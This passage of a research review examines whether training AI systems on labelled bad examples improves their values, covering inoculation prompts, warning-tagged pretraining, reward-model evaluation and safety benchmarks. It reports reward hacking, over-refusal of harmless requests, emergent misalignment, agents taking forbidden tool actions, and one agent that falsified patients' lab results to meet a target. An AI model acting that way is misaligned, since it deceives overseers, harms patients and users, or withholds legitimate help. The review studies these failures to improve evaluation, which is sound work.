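Their own results include something close to a failed replication. They used a version of the method from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), which mixes in clean examples under neutral, unrelated and opposite instructions. The method barely changed the rate of flattery in the model OLMo, which was 14.7 per cent with it and 14.9 per cent without inoculation. OLMo's harassment score rose from 8.8 to 20.3 out of 100, although the scores of two other models fell.

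Africa and Holmes also tried to keep users from activating the trigger. They replaced the English instruction with a new token that nobody can type, and removed the token before use. In their main tests, models inoculated in English gave misaligned answers 12 to 32 per cent of the time when given the English instruction, compared with at most 8 per cent for models inoculated with the token. The new token didn't work against flattery or harassment. Where it worked, the harmful behaviour was still in the model, and an attacker with access to the model's parameters could restore part of it in two of the three models.

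Even so, developers use inoculation. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used it in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Removing bad text or labelling it

Models see most of their bad examples in pretraining, the first stage, in which they learn from web text. Developers often filter out the worst of this text. They can also use conditional training, which puts a code before each document to show what kind of text follows. Keskar and colleagues used such codes in 2019 to control a model's style and content. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues based them on human preference scores, so that people could later ask for the preferred kind of text. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that this made small models less toxic than fine-tuning did.

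Maini and colleagues compared filtering with several alternatives on models with 1.7 billion parameters. After pretraining, they trained each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and then trained it on school mathematics, which tends to weaken earlier safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards. From the third row on, each row adds something to the row above it.

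| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated completely safe | 43.8% |
| Unsafe text rewritten to explain the danger | 33.6% |
| Conversations that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons based on those refusals | 20.0% |
| Warning tags inside the original unsafe text | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model never trained on unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. But keeping only the safest text also removes much ordinary information, so the 5-point difference may have other causes.

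The rewritten texts, refusals and lessons replace a bad example with a good one about the same subject, so they do not show that the harmful originals are useful. Only the last row keeps the harmful text unchanged and tags it. The tags also let the model's learned ability to recognise harm guide what it writes. A search procedure can estimate how likely a warning tag is to follow each possible continuation, and discard the half with the highest estimates.

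In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They did not label the 4chan text as bad. With more of it, the models became better at detecting toxic language, and simple classifiers could identify toxicity more accurately from the models' internal activity. The models also wrote more toxic text, at least until 4chan made up a fifth of the data.

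Li and colleagues then tried to make the models less toxic. One technique, steering, shifts a model's internal activity away from the direction that represents toxicity. The table gives average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for one of their two tests.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
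| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the other model before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment tried. A clearer representation of toxicity apparently gives later training something more precise to suppress. Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the 4chan model. Steering also helped less once 4chan made up more than about 10 per cent of the data.

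The same comparison included a model trained conditionally, with a sentence before each text saying whether the text was toxic. When asked for non-toxic text, it had a toxicity score of 19.0 on this test, less than half the clean model's score. On the other test, it scored 30.1, only slightly below the clean model's 31.2.

### Does a model understand "not"?

People usually teach what to avoid by stating rules such as "Do not carry tea past the bed". Such a rule describes the forbidden act, so it works only if "not" reverses the effect of the words around it.

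In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then negated versions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40 per cent and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52 per cent. The more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer.

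Yoon and colleagues traced the cause inside four of the models. Negation weakens the parts of the network that retrieve "Madrid", strengthens those that represent cities in general, and activates others that make a habitual substitute, such as "Paris", more likely. The model doesn't use its knowledge of the right answer to work out what to exclude. It repeats "Madrid" when the weakening isn't strong enough, and it does especially badly when the right answer is also the habitual substitute.

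They then trained one model to handle negation better. Unlikelihood training and direct preference optimisation made it change its answer almost every time on questions like those in training, but only 54 and 43 per cent of the new answers, respectively, were of the right kind, such as a city when the question called for one. Their own method makes a bigger correction when the model is more confident in its original answer, and trains the model towards its existing alternatives. With this method, the model changed its answer 97 per cent of the time, and the new answer was nearly always of the right kind.

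These experiments used factual questions containing "not", so they don't show what happens when a model trains on thousands of prohibitions. Getting a negated question wrong is also different from being disposed to do harm. Still, the results give a reason not to rely on the word "not" alone, particularly for acts that a model already strongly favours. The Hitler experiment is more relevant, because there an instruction never to do something could bring the behaviour back.

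### When avoidance is more likely than imitation

The evidence suggests that a model is more likely to avoid copying bad text when a warning tag comes before it and that tag doesn't appear in normal use. Adding the tag early in training also helps. When Maini and colleagues used warning tags only in fine-tuning, the model complied with about 30 per cent of harmful requests after its mathematics training, compared with about 8 per cent when the tags had been in its pretraining data.

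The mark should cover the bad part of an example and leave out the rest. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes models that learned biology from text with a special token before hazardous sentences. Marking too few sentences left more of the dangerous knowledge available in ordinary use, while marking too many reduced the models' knowledge of ordinary virology. If a household marked every bad tea trip from start to finish, its model could similarly lose the careful steering in the hall.

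Bad examples can also be safer when the model wrote them itself in response to the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation instruction. With that instruction present, 21.6 per cent of its answers to other questions were misaligned when it had been trained on another model's false answers, compared with 11.6 per cent when it had been trained on its own. Training on its own answers caused no misalignment under similar or opposite instructions. Using self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

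A model is most likely to imitate bad examples when they are numerous, unrequested and similar to what people will later ask. In Betley and colleagues' work, 500 different examples of insecure code caused little misalignment and 6,000 caused a lot, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. A few unmarked recordings of the lodger may therefore do little harm, but a large archive would need headings marking them as bad examples, along with many recordings of careful trips through the same room without such headings.

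## How can one test whether bad examples improved the learned values?

Suppose a family trains its robot on recordings of bad trips, and the robot stops carrying tea past the sleeping child's bed. It may have learned that hot tea endangers children, or only that it should keep off one strip of floor. Either way, it avoids every violation in the recordings. To show that the bad examples improved its values, the family needs evidence that the robot chooses better in situations the recordings didn't cover, including harmless ones that resemble a violation.

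The family should also decide in advance what would count as an improvement. A sensible standard is that expected harm falls for kinds of violation the robot has never seen, and over-avoidance doesn't rise much.

### Five training conditions

| Condition | Training data |
|---|---|
| Positives only | 100 good trips |
| More positives | 200 good trips |
| Negatives | 100 good trips and 100 bad ones, with severity ratings |
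| Shuffled labels | The same 200 trips, with the good and bad labels dealt out at random |
| Shuffled severities | The same 200 trips and labels, with the ratings dealt out at random among the bad trips |

The last four conditions should take the same amount of people's time, even if that means different numbers of trips. If staging and rating a bad trip takes three minutes and recording a good one takes one, the second condition should get 300 extra good trips instead of 100.

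Comparing the first two conditions shows how much extra data helps when all of it is good. The comparison between adding negative examples and adding more positive ones matters most in practice, because the family has to decide which kind to spend its next hour labelling.

The shuffled-label condition uses the same trips as the negatives condition. If the two do equally well, the benefit came from seeing more of the house, not from the labels. But shuffling also puts a bad label on about half the good trips, which could make this condition worse than having no extra data. The gap between the two conditions would then overstate how much correct labels help. If the learner can use unlabelled recordings, adding the bad trips without labels is a control that avoids these false labels.

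Shuffling the severity ratings leaves every verdict correct, but a scald might get the rating meant for a drip. If the results don't get worse, either the learner ignored the ratings or the robot never had to choose between a small harm and a large one during the test.

A setting such as α or λ that suits one condition may work badly for another. Engineers should therefore tune each condition separately, with equal effort, on trips that contain none of the test violations. They should also repeat the experiment with different bad trips, since a small set may happen to be unusually informative.

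### Regret and the distance between reward functions

In a simulator, engineers can write the true reward function themselves and calculate

regret = true reward of the best policy − true reward of the policy trained on the learned reward.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this kind of test can mislead. A policy may do badly because its training failed, even though the learned reward was right, or it may do well even though the reward was wrong. For example, a robot that wrongly prefers going past the bed to waiting in the kitchen has zero regret until something blocks the way round.

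Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the reward functions directly, using a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It ignores differences that can't affect the best policy. One such difference is shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a situation and takes it back when the robot leaves. To remove shaping, EPIC replaces the reward for going from situation s to situation s′ by action a with

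R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for situations and actions drawn at random, and γ is the factor that makes later rewards count less. Any shaping bonus in the first term cancels against the averages. EPIC then calculates how strongly the two adjusted reward functions correlate over a sample of steps:

distance = √((1 − correlation) ÷ 2)

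The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones. Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change it, but misjudging how bad a scald is relative to a stain can. Suppose the true reward is −1 for a stain and −5,000 for a scald, the learned reward is −1 and −5, and both are 0 for every other step. Ignoring shaping, a sample of 1,000 steps with 100 stains and one scald gives a correlation of 0.46 and a distance of 0.52, but the distance is 0 if the sample has no scald.

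Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance guarantees low regret if the sample adequately covers the steps that the trained policies take. To see what happens when it doesn't, they built a reward function called Mirage for a maze in which a point must go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The table shows how far Mirage and two learned reward functions are from the true reward on three samples of steps.

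| Reward function | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert's steps | Distance, mixture | True reward of a policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned by adversarial IRL | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | under 0.001 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Mirage appears almost perfect when tested on the expert's steps, yet it produces the worst policy in the table. Only testing on the mixture of random and expert steps shows this flaw.

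The later *STARC* measures (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) take into account how actions lead to outcomes, which EPIC leaves out. The most successful version replaces each reward with the advantage of the action over random behaviour, divides by the overall size of the result, and then measures the distance. The paper proves that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Over 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, this version had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between two equivalent reward functions was about 0.9 instead of zero, but the estimates still put the five reward functions in the expected order, so they were useful for ranking.

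A family's recordings cover few of the possible steps. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10-by-10 grid. The grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between squares, but a robot that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The missing transitions distort EPIC's averages, so Nyanhongo and colleagues add averages designed for sparse samples.

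All these distances require a true reward function, which no household has. Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a stand-in to a large set of human data. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true one. But someone still has to show that the stand-in is within 0.05, and a stand-in fitted to the same people's labels may share the learned reward's mistakes.

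### What happens under strong optimisation?

In the maze test, adversarial IRL trained a policy and a reward function together. That policy scored −5.4, about the same as a policy trained on the true reward, so checking the learned reward only on the first policy's routes would have revealed little. When Gleave and colleagues trained a new policy from scratch on the learned reward, it scored −27.3. The learned reward was reasonable along the first policy's routes but wrong in places the new policy reached.

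Skalse and colleagues point out that accuracy on a test set holds only for situations like those in the set, and optimisation leads the learner into different ones. Suppose a learned reward scores 999 in every 1,000 tea trips correctly, but gives its highest score to the remaining one, in which the robot throws the cup over the bed. Its accuracy on held-out trips is 99.9 per cent, yet a robot that picks the best-scoring of 100 random plans will throw the cup about 10 per cent of the time. With 1,000 plans, the figure rises to 63 per cent, and with 5,000, to over 99 per cent.

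*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar failure in a language model trained for legal reasoning. Between training steps 15 and 45, the reward it was trained on rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. By the end of training, its answers contained more citations and legal jargon. On a larger held-out set, 141 answers had changed from right to wrong and four from wrong to right.

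An experiment therefore needs to test each condition at several strengths of optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the true improvement:

improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, K is how far training may move the policy from its starting point, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With K at 5, the limit is 3.2σ whether there are 10,000 relevant comparisons or 20,000, so weak optimisation can make a larger dataset look useless. With K at 20, doubling the relevant comparisons from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the limit only from 4.45σ to 4.60σ, or about 3 per cent, so "more positives" may gain little over "positives only" even when nothing is wrong with the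 extra data. Aouad and colleagues' experiments used a large reward model in place of people, and the results closely matched the predicted pattern.

Benchmarks of reward models mostly measure accuracy. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model usually has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. The highest-ranked model averaged 84.1 per cent overall and scored 96.7 per cent on safety. Across 113 reward models, the overall score correlated at 0.87 with results from using the reward model to pick the best of 16 answers.

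The score predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 per cent trained about equally good language models, and some of the highest scorers did worse because they came from a different model family than the model being trained. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. Their safety questions also have one answer that declines and three that comply, so a reward model that simply favoured refusals could score well.

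### New violations and harmless lookalikes

To test transfer, the family can leave whole kinds of violation out of training. It might train the robot on trips past the bed and spills on the carpet, test it near the cat and the fish tank, and then repeat the experiment with different kinds left out.

The test should also separate things that always occur together in the recordings. If every recorded violation involves a child in the bed, the family can test the robot with a child asleep on the sofa and with an empty bed. A robot that has learned to protect children will avoid the sofa but go past the empty bed, while one that has learned to avoid the bed will go past the sofa even with the child on it.

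Changes for the worse can also appear far from the training data, as when models trained on insecure code gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. A language model's good conduct in chat may not carry over to its actions. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five models harmful requests in ordinary chat, then matching requests with software tools available, such as one for placing trades or changing a student's grade. Of the requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10 and 52 per cent led to a forbidden action when it had tools. Some of this gap may come from phrasing, because the second version of each request named specific tools.

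Command R 7B had the lowest rate of unsafe actions partly because it often used no tool at all. It used a tool on only 11 per cent of harmful requests, but every one of those uses was unsafe. On harmless requests, it used tools 40 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B.

Over-avoidance therefore needs its own test. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured both kinds of error in 21 open-weight models. The table gives some of their results on OR-Bench, a set of requests that includes many harmless ones with alarming wording.

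| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and still gave many unsafe answers, so a high refusal rate is weak evidence that a model recognises harm well. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who expressed pride in being Jewish.

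Newer models still vary in how often they refuse acceptable requests. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that take audio input, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8 per cent of requests that only seemed harmful. Adding a written description of the background reduced such refusals on average in every model. Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity tests of its coding agent, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more acceptable ones. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless responses and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of recent models.

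Some harm scores don't reveal this problem. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that its scale puts refusals in the least harmful category, so a model can get a low harm score just by refusing often.

### How badly do agents behave?

Agents are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents break rules to meet a target. In one of the 40 scenarios, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model overwrote the laboratory results of 25 other patients to make them eligible.

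Four language models scored each run from 0 to 5, with 3 or more meaning a deliberate violation. The share of runs with a violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20. Models often condemned their own conduct when asked about it afterwards, so testing only whether they could recognise violations would have missed the problem.

Weighting violations by severity can change the ranking. Llama 4 Maverick had fewer violations than GPT-5.5 (16.2 compared with 21.2 per cent of runs) but a higher average severity (1.68 compared with 0.71). Its violations are too few to produce that average, so the judges must also have considered many of its other runs careless. The average also has a common weakness of graded scales, because two careless runs scored 2 count for nearly as much as one catastrophe scored 5.

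An agent can also get a low harm score because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, a benchmark described in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), therefore records refusals separately from how much of a harmful task the agent completes. An agent that agrees to commit fraud but fails gets a low harm score and is not counted as refusing.

Easy benchmarks can't distinguish between training conditions. According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), models pass 92 to 94 per cent of items in several parts of HELM Safety, a widely used collection of tests, and 67 per cent in HarmBench, its hardest part. But 100 of HarmBench's 400 prompts ask for copyrighted text, so an unweighted failure rate gives reproducing a song lyric the same weight as helping with a chemical weapon.

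### How many trials does rare harm need?

If violations occur independently with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a test finds no violations, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n. For 300 trials, the limit is about 1 per cent.

| Violation rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no violations |
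|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If one violation occurs, the number of trials required rises from 2,995 to more than 4,700. Showing that one condition is safer than another takes even more trials. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the family would need about 23,500 trials in each condition.

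A clean record of 300 trips is weak evidence when the harm is severe. If a scald counts as 5,000 points, a scald rate of 1 per cent means an expected harm of 50 points per trip, which is more than the 30 points per trip from a robot that stains the carpet every time.

The trials also have to be independent, because repeating one scenario shows almost nothing about how a model would behave in another. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, which consisted of two versions of each of 40 scenarios. Li and colleagues therefore base their upper limit on 40 scenarios and report 8.81 per cent. Their method is slightly stricter than the one above, and it would have given 4.5 per cent if they had treated all 80 runs as independent.

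### Who should judge the results?

The people who supplied the bad examples should judge some of the robot's new trips, since the robot is supposed to have learned their values. Others who live with the robot should judge some too. Suppose one rater in ten disagrees with the rest about every pair of trips. A learned reward that always matches the majority is 90 per cent accurate overall but wrong every time for that rater. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a learned reward can have high accuracy on held-out preferences and still fail systematically for a minority of raters.

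Predicting individuals' preferences is harder still. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranks reward models by how well they do this, but its rankings correlated at only 0.26 and 0.37 with the models' performance in two practical uses. The two benchmarks it was compared with did worse.

Raters shouldn't know which condition produced a trip, because someone who spent a week staging violations may want to see that they helped. The family can mix trips from all five conditions in random order and stop each video before it shows the outcome. Afterwards, it can ask raters to guess the condition. If they are right much more than one time in five, the videos contained clues to the condition.

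When raters disagree, combining their scores can hide a serious objection. Li and colleagues use the median, so a run that one rater scores 5 and three raters score 0 gets a 0. Keeping the individual ratings and having raters discuss the runs they disagree on most is safer. Showing each rater a few runs twice helps separate carelessness from real disagreement about values.

Language models can judge far more cases than people can, but they may make the same mistakes as each other. In Gupta and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 decided which answers were refusals, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it 97.4 per cent of the time. Both models come from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with people would be. Al Hasan and Biswas used judges from two model families. These judges agreed closely about over-refusal but differed substantially about which answers were harmful,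 so human checks are most valuable for judgements of harm.

### Applying the checklist to two earlier studies

Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE with and without bad examples and estimated how many good ones would have given the same benefit, which partly answers the question of labelling budgets. They didn't include a condition with shuffled labels, so some of the gain could have come from having more recordings. The bad trajectories showed poor skill rather than harm, so the study couldn't test whether the system learned how severe violations are, avoided new kinds of violation, or wrongly avoided harmless behaviour that resembles a violation.

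Shiarlis and colleagues compared learning from successes alone with learning from the same successes plus failures, so the second learner had more recordings. Their robot test also had no human validation, and even its "true" rewards were learned. People could have rated the robot's trips for politeness without knowing which method had produced each one.
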